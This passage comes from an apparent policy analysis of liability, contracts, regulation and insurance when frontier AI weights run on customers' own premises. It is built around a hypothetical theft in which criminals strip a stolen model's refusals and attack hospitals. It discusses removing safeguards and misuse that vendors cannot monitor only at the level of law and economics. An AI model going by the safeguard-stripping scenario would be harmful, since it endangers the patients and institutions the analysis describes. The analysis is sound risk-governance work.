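| Mistral, direct | 12 months' payments | No | Its direct costs, up to $40 million |

The first two rows assume that the vendor used its hosted terms on site, which a careful vendor would not do. In the wording that ConductAtlas quotes, Cohere also caps either party's liability at 12 months' fees. Large customers negotiate, and the two sides often compromise on a separate, higher cap for data breaches. If the bank accepted a cap of ten times its annual fees for a leak of the weights, the vendor could recover $400 million, only 10% of its loss.

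### Notice, audits and limits on use

A contract can also help the vendor discover a leak early. Mistral AI's (2026) additional terms for models on customers' own machines require the customer to report any suspected or actual disclosure of the weights immediately. The customer must also take the steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, and pay for them. Customers under the hosted contracts don't hold the weights, so they only have to report promptly that someone has got into their account.

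Mistral can audit an on-site customer that bought directly from it once a year, with access to the customer's premises and computers, and charges the customer for the audit if it finds a breach. It must give these customers ten business days' notice, and those that bought through a reseller 30. For reseller customers, an outside firm must do the audit. An audit might uncover a forgotten backup or a copy on an unlicensed server. It would not have stopped the bank's employee, and the notice would give managers who had made forbidden copies two to six weeks to delete them.

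When a contract made through a partner ends, the customer has seven days to destroy every copy and certify that it has done so. This includes models it has customised, so a bank would lose the results of its own fine-tuning.

Contracts also restrict use. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models or duplicating the service, and require them to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use it. ConductAtlas interprets Mistral's Usage Policy as covering only products that Mistral hosts itself, though the partner terms separately forbid illegal use.

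Some clauses shift risk to customers who turn off or ignore safeguards. A customer that deactivates Mistral's output filters is solely responsible for what the model then produces. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, the company's promise to cover copyright claims over a model's answers does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. Such clauses give an honest company a reason to keep the filters on, but they do little to deter an employee planning a crime.

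### The contracts for AI Factories

The two contracts that matter most for on-site Claude, AWS's contract with the AI Factory customer and its contract with Anthropic, do not appear to be public. They would show whether a bank's liability for a leak is capped, what AWS owes Anthropic if an AWS technician takes the weights, who may inspect the site, and how quickly each party must tell the others about a theft. The on-site terms for OpenAI's models do not appear to be public either.

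When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock in the public cloud, Anthropic is the seller and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The customer therefore has a contract with Anthropic without having to negotiate one. If AI Factories work the same way, Anthropic could sue a bank directly for a leak, subject to the usual liability cap.

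Outposts, an older AWS product, also puts AWS's machines in customers' buildings. Its service terms (AWS, 2026) make the customer responsible for physical security and for any damage to the equipment that AWS did not cause. The customer must let only AWS's people access the machines, except in emergencies or with AWS's written approval, and must accept that the machines may contain tamper monitoring. AWS's security promises do not apply where they depend on control of the building. An AI Factory customer, such as a bank, would probably face similar terms and be responsible if a cleaner opened a rack.

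AWS's (2026) general customer agreement adds an uncapped indemnity. The customer must cover third-party claims against AWS and its licensors over any use of the services under the customer's account. The customer is also responsible for what intruders do in that account, unless AWS's own breach let them in. If a criminal used a bank's stolen login to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued AWS, the bank might have to pay the whole claim. The bank would owe no more than a year's payments for harm to AWS itself.

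Anthropic's terms could have the same lopsided result in the leaked-model case. The bank indemnifies the vendor against claims arising from use that breaks certain rules, including the ban on duplicating the service. If the hospitals won $1 billion from the vendor, the vendor could argue that the indemnity covers their claim because the bank's employee copied the model. The bank might then owe 25 times as much for the hospitals' loss as for the vendor's, although the vendor's loss was four times as large. But the bank would object that criminals who found a file online eight months later were not its users.

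### What trade-secret law adds for the vendor

A vendor can also rely on trade-secret law, which applies to people who never signed its contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar condition. Model weights fit the definition well. Copyright is less certain to protect them, because they are produced by training rather than written by a person.

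Courts don't expect perfect security, but a vendor that sends usable weights to 100 customers needs to show that it took care. Written confidentiality duties, encryption, limiting access to a few people and the audits described above would all help. After the Mistral leak, Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which a defendant could have quoted to argue that the company had not taken enough care.

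The employee is the easiest person to sue, but the vendor will not recover $4 billion from them. An American court can award the vendor its actual loss, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. The employee can also go to prison.

Suing the bank for its employee's theft is harder, because an employer is usually liable only for what employees do as part of their jobs. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons posted the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues online. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Morrisons did not have to compensate them, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta and not the company's business. A bank would make the same argument if an employee leaked a model. If the bank also has a contract like Anthropic's, the cap covers related claims whatever their legal form.

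The vendor can ask a court to order websites and competitors to stop using the copy. This works best in the first hours, because the law stops protecting a secret once it is widely known. In 2004, a California appeals court refused to uphold an injunction against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had already spread so widely that it might no longer have been secret. Large companies with reputations to protect would probably avoid a model they knew was stolen, but anonymous users would not.

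### What outsiders can claim

The cap in the bank's contract does not bind the hospitals or their patients. They could sue the bank, the vendor or both for *negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care towards someone you legally owe it to. They would have to prove that the carelessness caused their harm.

The criminals' involvement makes the claim harder, because courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. They sometimes do when the crime was foreseeable and the first party made it easy. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a bulldozer's owners left it unlocked overnight, and drunken men started it and could not stop it. California's Supreme Court held that the owners should have taken more care, because people were likely to meddle with the bulldozer and a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous. A patient's lawyer would compare unencrypted weights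 to the unlocked bulldozer. The argument would be stronger if the vendor had warned the bank that the model could attack computer networks.

Even then, the patients may be unable to show in court that the leak made any difference if an open-weight model of similar ability was already available at the time of the attack.

Many victims of cyberattacks also lose only money, and negligence law often doesn't compensate for purely financial loss, so the injured patients have a better claim than a company that had to close for a week.

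*Product liability* is a possible alternative, because a person hurt by a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user. The chatbot in that case was running as its maker had released it, so the case is of limited help to someone harmed by a thief using an altered copy of a model.

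The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Liability depends partly on control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains responsible for defects that appear later, including those caused by its failure to provide a security update, but not if the owner failed to install an update it provided. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes responsible as its manufacturer.

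A vendor whose partner updates the model in an AI Factory would therefore keep more of this liability than one whose customer ignores its updates. In the leaked-model case, the vendor would argue that it never put the stolen copy on the market and that the criminals had modified it by removing the refusals. The patients would answer that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If a court agreed, the patients would have a case, because a third party's crime does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability under the directive. The hospitals could not claim under the directive because it only allows claims by individuals.

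### Who could prevent the leak most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose encryption and monitoring would cost the bank $1.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a leak from 0.5% to 0.1%. If a leak does $5 billion of harm, as in this case, that reduction prevents an average of $20 million of harm a year, so the package is clearly worth buying. But if the bank expects to pay no more than its $40 million cap, it saves an average of only $160,000 a year and has no financial reason to buy the package. Its liability would have to reach $375 million for the savings to cover the cost.

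The vendor's $4 billion loss may overstate the harm to society, because some of it is a gain to competitors and to people who get a good model cheaply. But the precaution still saves $4 million a year if we count only the $1 billion of damage to the hospitals and patients.

Removing the cap would help only if the customer could pay. For a software company with $300 million in assets, any larger judgment means bankruptcy, so it will treat a $5 billion liability as if it were $300 million. The same precaution is then worth $1.2 million a year to the company, which is less than it costs. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The problem grows with the size of the harm, so liability is least effective against the catastrophes people worry about most.

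The cap looks more sensible when the vendor can prevent the loss more cheaply than the bank can. A vendor can design encryption once, use it at 100 sites, and refuse to send the weights to anyone who won't install it. It has a strong incentive to do this because the cap leaves it with at least $3.96 billion of its own loss. The bank is still better placed to vet its staff and notice that one of them is copying large files, so a good contract would make each side pay for failures in its own part of the work.

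The vendor guards a model to protect its own profits, though, and a model can stop being profitable while it is still dangerous. Without some liability to outsiders, the parties to the contract have little financial reason to guard an outdated model.

### Making the developer liable

Hendrycks and colleagues would close this gap by making developers legally liable for what their models do. They argue that developers have the most control over a general-purpose model and are often best placed to reduce its risks. *Strict liability*, which applies even when a developer has not been careless, would give developers a reason to reduce those risks and to buy insurance. The price of a model would then come closer to its full cost to society.

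This argument depends on control, so it is strong for a hosted service and fairly strong for an AI Factory, where the vendor and AWS can still change the model together. It is weaker when the customer operates the machines, because the developer then controls the training, the choice of customer and the encryption, but not the daily security. If the developer had to pay for every leak, a bank would have even less reason to be careful, unless it had to reimburse the developer. Developer liability would therefore work badly with a $40 million cap.

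Another objection is that makers do not normally pay for crimes that people commit with their products. A car company doesn't compensate a bank when robbers escape in one of its cars, and since 2005 American law has protected gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal use of their guns. Supporters can answer that a model may do much of a hacker's work, whereas a car doesn't help plan a robbery. Strict liability might also discourage vendors from selling models for on-site use, even to customers who would use them well.

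The judgment-proof problem applies to developers too. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for the hospital attack but not for a pandemic that killed millions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer had taken, so that the developer pays while it is still solvent. However, courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree widely about such chances.

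### Duties that follow the developer into the customer's building

Regulators can require precautions before anyone is hurt, and the main AI laws place most of these duties on the developer, even when someone else operates the machines the model runs on.

The EU AI Act does this most clearly. A developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (in practice, one of the most capable models) must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't exempt infrastructure in a customer's building, so a vendor could be responsible for the security of a room it has no right to enter. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the EU's *Code of Practice* for these models (2025) also promised to report a theft of weights within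 five days of learning about it. They can learn quickly about a theft on a customer's site only if the customer tells them, which is why Mistral's clause on immediate notice matters in practice.

A customer that uses AI for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, must itself arrange human oversight and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. A small amount of fine-tuning does not make the customer the model's new developer. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model.

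California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the vendor in this case might have nothing to report until the attack on the hospitals, eight months after the leak. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These fines go to the state and don't compensate the patients.

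The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a network by mistake. But criminals who direct a stolen model against a hospital intend what it does, so the rule might not help the patients.

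| Law | Who has the main duty | What it means after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, for the model's security; the customer, for its own high-risk uses | The EU can fine the developer even if the bank ran the machines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and anyone who substantially modifies the product | Injured patients can sue, but the vendor will point to the theft and the changes |
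| California's SB 53 | Large developers | The developer reports the theft if it leads to death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | A shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| Draft US SAFE AI Act | The developer | Liability for unintended actions, which may not include a thief's attack |

Under export controls, sending weights abroad is an export even if the vendor's partner keeps control of them. In October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a Chinese vendor could let a foreign bank use a model running in Shanghai but might need a licence to install the same model on the bank's premises. Until the final list takes effect,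 companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Models that developers have already released openly are exempt.

The United States almost drew a similar distinction. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May, just before companies had to comply. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 was broader in one respect because it also stopped foreign nationals from using the hosted model. A vendor with on-site customers abroad has to plan for both kinds of rule. Anthropic's standard terms already forbid customers from exporting the service or giving anyone access to it where the law prohibits this, so a bank that copied weights to a foreign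 branch could break both the contract and the law, even if nobody stole the weights.

### What insurers cover

An insurer could in principle pay what the bank cannot, but ordinary policies have large gaps. Cyber insurance typically covers investigating a breach, restoring systems, business lost during the interruption and claims over leaked personal data. It commonly excludes the value of stolen trade secrets, which is the vendor's main loss. Business liability policies often exclude obligations a company took on only by contract, so if a bank agreed to Mistral's partner terms without a liability cap, its insurer might not pay.

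Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. That exclusion would not necessarily apply if a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, but it probably would if the service later used the model to shut down a country's hospitals.

Some insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI risks in general. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, had drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several other kinds of policy, ruling out claims from almost any use or development of AI. A customer that bought its policy before installing a model should check the wording at renewal.

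Specialist AI insurance exists, but it mostly covers poor performance, and the stolen model in this case worked very well. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's for claims caused by an AI tool underperforming.

Developers' insurance is small compared with their possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even the full amount would pay for less than a third of the damage to the hospitals and patients.

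Insurers have reason to be cautious because they have hardly any past leaks to estimate the risk from, and the price depends heavily on that estimate. If the yearly chance of a leak is 0.5%, an insurer must charge $20 million a year, half of what the bank pays for the model, just to cover the expected payout on the vendor's $4 billion loss. At 0.1%, it must charge $4 million. If an insurer offered the lower price only to customers with attested hardware and outside audits, the bank would have a reason to buy the precautions that its cap discourages.

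The other reason is that one leaked model can harm thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers can spread the cost of unrelated fires across many customers, but this works badly when all the claims arrive together.

American nuclear law deals with a comparable problem by making plant operators share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, all reactor owners contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. The Act directs liability to the operator, who runs the plant and can keep it safe. Lawmakers copying that system for AI would first have to decide whether the operator of an on-site model is the bank, AWS or the developer. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any of them to carry insurance.

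## When vendors gain from on-site deployment and when they withhold models

If a vendor can recover little of its loss from a careless customer and insure little of the rest, it bears most of the commercial loss from a leak. It then has reason to deploy a model on a customer's site only if the sale pays enough to cover that risk.

### A simple model of the vendor's choice

On average, the vendor profits from an on-site deployment if

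M > C + qGT + λqrH

Here *M* is the yearly margin, the extra profit from the deployment before the vendor pays for added security, and *C* is the yearly cost of that security. The deployment raises the yearly chance of theft by *q*. The vendor earns *G* a year from being ahead of its competitors and has a lead of *T* years, so a theft that ends the lead costs it about *GT*.

The last term covers harm to outsiders. In it, *r* is the chance that the theft leads to a catastrophe, *H* is the harm if it does, and λ is the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that the vendor would have to pay.

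Suppose a deal with a bank has a margin of $40 million, the added security costs $10 million, and the chance of theft rises by 0.5 percentage points. Being ahead of competitors is worth $16 billion a year to the vendor, which pays nothing for harm to outsiders. With a three-month lead, a theft costs the vendor $4 billion, or $20 million a year on average, so it gains $10 million from the deal. With a six-month lead, the average loss doubles to $40 million and the vendor is $10 million worse off. It breaks even with a lead of four and a half months.

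Now suppose a theft has a 2% chance of leading to a catastrophe that does $200 billion of harm. The expected harm to outsiders is 0.5% × 2% × $200 billion, or $20 million a year. Whether the deal is still profitable depends on how much of that harm the vendor pays for.

| Lead | Share of outsiders' harm the vendor pays | Margin after security | Expected loss from theft | Expected payment to outsiders | Vendor's yearly result |
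|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | $30m | $20m | $0 | $10m gain |
| 6 months | None | $30m | $40m | $0 | $10m loss |
| 3 months | Half | $30m | $20m | $10m | Breaks even |
| 3 months | All | $30m | $20m | $20m | $10m loss |

These numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to *q*, the hardest one to know. With a three-month lead and no liability to outsiders, the vendor gains if *q* is below 0.75% and loses if it is above. A vendor could not learn from experience at one site whether *q* is above or below 0.75%, since even a 1% yearly risk means an average of a century between thefts.

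The first customer may also be the least profitable. Suppose the lead is six months and 0.4 percentage points of the 0.5% risk come from a flaw that every site would share. With one site, the vendor loses $10 million on average. A second site adds only its local risk of 0.1%, which costs $8 million on average, so the second site earns the vendor $22 million and the pair earns about $12 million. A vendor that would refuse a single bank might therefore accept several that use the same system, provided the extra sites don't attract much more effort from attackers.

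When a partner runs the system, its interests can also differ from the vendor's. If AWS and Anthropic split the $40 million equally and AWS paid for the security, AWS would earn $10 million however far ahead Claude was. Anthropic would break even with a three-month lead and lose $20 million with a six-month one. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so it would bear part of that loss, but Anthropic still has good reason to set the security requirements itself.

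The model also needs a term for misuse by people with authorised access. This term is λ*uH*, where *u* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that such misuse adds. Encrypting the weights lowers *q* but not *u*. If *u* is one in 20,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and a vendor that paid half of all harm would go from breaking even to losing $5 million a year.

The formula also treats each year as a separate decision, but a vendor that waits can still add the site next year, while one whose model is stolen cannot take the copy back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that later improvements can take an open-weight model's abilities well beyond what testers found before its release. The same could happen to a stolen copy, so a vendor may underestimate *r* when it signs the contract. Both points favour waiting when the vendor is unsure.

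### Older models, rivals and unpaid harm

A vendor should be more willing to send out its older models. When a model is only one month ahead of the competition, the expected loss from theft falls to about $6.7 million, so a margin of $17 million is enough. But the margin also shrinks as the model ages. Once a free model is as good, a theft costs the vendor almost nothing, but few customers would pay much for the vendor's version.

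There is a safety argument for the same order. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers who plan to publish weights offer a hosted version first, and publish only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. A cautious vendor and a purely commercial one could therefore follow the same schedule, so an outsider could not infer a vendor's motive from the schedule alone.

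Open-weight rivals push vendors towards on-site deployment in two ways. They shorten the vendor's lead, which alone can turn the $10 million loss in the example into a gain. They can also raise *M*, which depends on what the customer would do otherwise. If the vendor already earns $25 million a year from selling the bank its hosted service, moving the bank on site for $40 million adds only $15 million, which is too little. But if the bank is about to leave for an open-weight model on its own servers, the vendor will lose the $25 million anyway, so the whole $40 million counts towards *M*.

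Vendors may release too much when they aren't liable for all the harm to outsiders. With λ at zero, the vendor in the example accepts the deal with any lead below four and a half months. If it had to pay for all the harm to outsiders, it would accept only with a lead below six weeks. With a lead between those two limits, the deal is profitable only because outsiders bear some of the harm. Some of these deals may still be good for society, since the bank may get more out of the model than it pays for. But the vendor has no financial reason to check whether that benefit outweighs the harm.

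### What customers do if the vendor refuses

If Anthropic will not let a bank run Claude on site, the bank can install an open-weight model instead. No vendor then supplies classifiers to detect misuse, corrects them or withdraws the model, so refusing the sale could increase the risk of misuse.

Suppose the bank's switch to an open-weight model raises the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse by 0.003 percentage points. Refusing to sell then adds $6 million of expected harm but avoids the $20 million from theft, so it still protects outsiders on balance. If hardware protection cut *q* to 0.1%, the expected harm from theft would be $4 million, and refusing would increase the total expected harm to outsiders. The argument for selling is therefore much stronger for a well-protected system than for a licence that leaves usable weights on the bank's servers.

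It also matters whom a refusal delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical study of open-weight releases, measures part of a release's marginal risk by how long withholding would delay each kind of actor. By the same measure, refusing an on-site deployment delays an intelligence service that would have stolen the bank's copy until it can get an equally good model elsewhere, but it doesn't delay a criminal who is content with a model anyone can download.

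Sometimes the delay is very short. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical questions about biological risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Withholding the closed model from a bank would have denied an attacker little of the capability those questions measured. Withholding it would have mattered more for long tasks on which closed models were further ahead.

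According to the same paper, competitive and geopolitical pressure discourages any one developer from holding back. With Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models both coming to AI Factories, each company can reasonably expect the other to take a customer it turns away. The company that refused would then lose the sale, and the customer would still have a powerful closed model on site.

### What the customer saves or pays

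The customer's alternatives limit what a vendor can charge. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long an organisation must run an open-weight model on its own hardware before this becomes cheaper than paying for a hosted closed model. It divides the cost of the graphics chips by the monthly saving, which is what a hosted service would charge for the same number of tokens minus the cost of electricity.

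| Open-weight model | Cost of chips | Months to break even with Claude 4 Opus | Months to break even with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (small) | $2,000 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B (medium) | $30,000 | 3.9 | 30.9 |
| Kimi-K2 (large) | $240,000 | 8.7 | 69.3 |

Claude 4 Opus cost far more per token than GPT-5, so the choice of hosted model affects the cost comparison as much as the size of the open-weight model does. Pan and colleagues conclude that running large models locally is worthwhile mainly for organisations with very heavy use or strict rules on where data must stay.

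The break-even calculation probably favours local hardware, because it assumes the chips work at full capacity throughout business hours. A bank that used Kimi-K2 half as much would need about 17 months to break even with Claude 4 Opus. The calculation also assumes two output tokens for each input token, whereas a bank that summarises long credit files mostly pays for input, which is cheaper.

The largest omitted cost is staff. Replacing GPT-5 with Kimi-K2 saves about $3,400 a month, but one engineer on an illustrative $150,000 a year costs $12,500 a month, so the bank would never break even. Replacing Claude 4 Opus saves about $28,000 a month, which would still cover the engineer, but the bank would take about 16 months to break even.

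Those were 2025 prices. Ergo, the open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, allows a newer comparison because customers can either download it or rent it on Bedrock. Gupta's *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* reports that Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. A suitable server with eight Nvidia chips sells for $400,000 to $500,000. With the mix of tokens that Pan and colleagues assumed, a customer would have to process about 190 billion tokens before the Bedrock bill matched the price of a $450,000 server, without counting electricity or staff. Gupta also reports a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using Bedrock.

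Many customers, then, pay extra for on-site AI to get privacy. A bank whose alternative is to run an open-weight model privately for $15 million a year might value Claude's better work at another $60 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $75 million for Claude on site. If a better open-weight model cut that advantage to $20 million, the most the bank should pay would fall to $35 million. Open-weight rivals give vendors a reason to offer models on site, but they also hold down the price, and a strong enough rival could leave too little margin to justify the cost of securing the model.

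No published study compares these costs with those of a closed model in an AI Factory, because AWS does not publish its price. Some buyers would not accept a closed model there at any price. Cornelißen argues that an organisation that must be able to keep operating after a vendor stops cooperating has to use an open model. A vendor could meet that need by letting customers operate its closed model themselves, but this would usually raise the risk of theft.

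### How vendors have behaved so far

Claude does not fit well with the prediction that vendors will offer older models on-site first. Amazon's announcement of on-site Claude links the name Opus to version 5.5, the current one. Cornelißen reports that new models will reach AI Factories when they appear in AWS's regions, so on-site customers shouldn't have to wait until a model is older.

Anthropic's conduct is consistent with two explanations. AWS's control of the machines may keep *q* low. If *q* is 0.1%, the vendor in the example would profit with any lead of up to about 22 months, and would gain little by holding a model back for half a year. Or Anthropic may put less weight on theft than the example assumes.

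However, Anthropic holds back its more capable models. On-site access to Fable varies by country, but KBY Technologies found no list of countries in AWS's announcement. If such a list showed that Fable was unavailable on-site in countries where customers can already use it as a hosted service, the reason would more likely be concern about the machines or the building than a general export rule.

Mythos gives a clearer indication of why vendors withhold models. It is Fable with fewer safeguards, so a thief would gain about as much from either, yet only Fable is on AWS's list for on-site use. Fear of theft cannot easily explain that difference. Misuse by people with access, the *u* in the extra term, is a greater danger with Mythos because it has fewer safeguards, which makes it poorly suited to a building where Anthropic cannot read the prompts.

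Other vendors fit the model to varying degrees. Mistral let customers run Medium 3 on their own machines at launch, which makes sense for a company with a short lead to protect. Google lets customers run Gemini on air-gapped systems, although it has far more to lose. Government buyers may pay enough to justify the risk, or Google may trust them and its hardware protection to keep *q* low. Google has not published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

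Amazon went to the other extreme with Ergo. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that anyone may download the weights, under a licence that is generous but not truly open source. Ergo's weights are no longer a secret that can be stolen, so *q* and *T* no longer matter to Amazon.

Amazon gave up less by publishing Ergo than Anthropic would by publishing its own models, because Ergo was not ahead of the best closed models. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo scored 65.4 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses that were held out of the training data, compared with 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 40.8 for the previous Opus. On much longer tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Customers with hard problems therefore still have a reason to pay for Claude, which Amazon also sells.

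The harm to outsiders needs a separate justification. When everyone has the weights, the chance that an attacker gets them is effectively 100%, so even a small chance of an additional catastrophe would outweigh any margin. Amazon's best defence is that people could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Ergo on most of the public tests. But Ergo beat Kimi on Amazon's private tests, so this defence is incomplete for some kinds of work.

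Amazon can also profit from a model it gives away. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips. Amazon also earns money when customers rent the model on Bedrock. Meta could likewise afford to give a model away in 2023 because its income came from advertising. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta tried to get the leaked LLaMA weights taken down in March of that year but let anyone download Llama 2 in July. A company that depends on selling access to its model would put more of its income at risk by making the same change.

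### Stated and inferred motives

Amazon's stated reasons for putting Claude on site include customers' data rules, their existing space and power, and a shortage of AI computing capacity caused by surging demand. The shortage would raise *M*, since a customer with a powered building supplies space and power that AWS would otherwise have to find or build. The three interested customers that Amazon names all cite rules on data location or confidentiality.

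Сизов suggests that Anthropic benefits from on-site deployment because companies increasingly choose open-weight models they can run themselves, and on-site Claude can be used in buildings that were closed to it before. This competitive motive is an inference that he does not attribute to Anthropic, whereas the point about better isolation hardware comes from Amazon itself.

Proprietary models face real competition from open-weight ones. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 7% of tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 on a Vercel service that passes developers' requests to many AI models. One software founder interviewed for the article considered it wasteful to use the best models for every task. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, also described a shift towards cheaper open models in an interview with Fortune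 (2026), which reported that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months.

These figures are weaker evidence about banks. Vercel's users are mostly software developers, and open models' share of tokens overstates their share of spending when they are cheaper. Gillin finds that large companies are matching models to tasks, not abandoning the leading ones. A survey by the research firm Futurum, which Gupta cites, is more relevant. It found open-weight models in production at 42% of businesses, mostly for routine work and for sensitive work, which on-site Claude is meant to win.

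| Decision | Reason the company has given | Reason one might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer Claude on site | Data rules, scarce capacity and better isolation hardware | Winning customers who would otherwise run open-weight models |
| Limit on-site Fable by country | None reported | Export rules, a shortage of chips or fear of theft |
| Leave Mythos off the on-site list | None reported | Fear of misuse where Anthropic cannot monitor it |
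| Publish Ergo's weights | Customers want control, and the US lacked a competitive open model | Selling more of AWS's cloud services and chips |

A vendor's stated motive may not be its main one, even if it isn't hiding any others. Amazon cites its customers' legal needs, but it may also want to keep those customers from leaving, because a bank that cannot send its files to a hosted model is the customer most likely to install an open-weight one.
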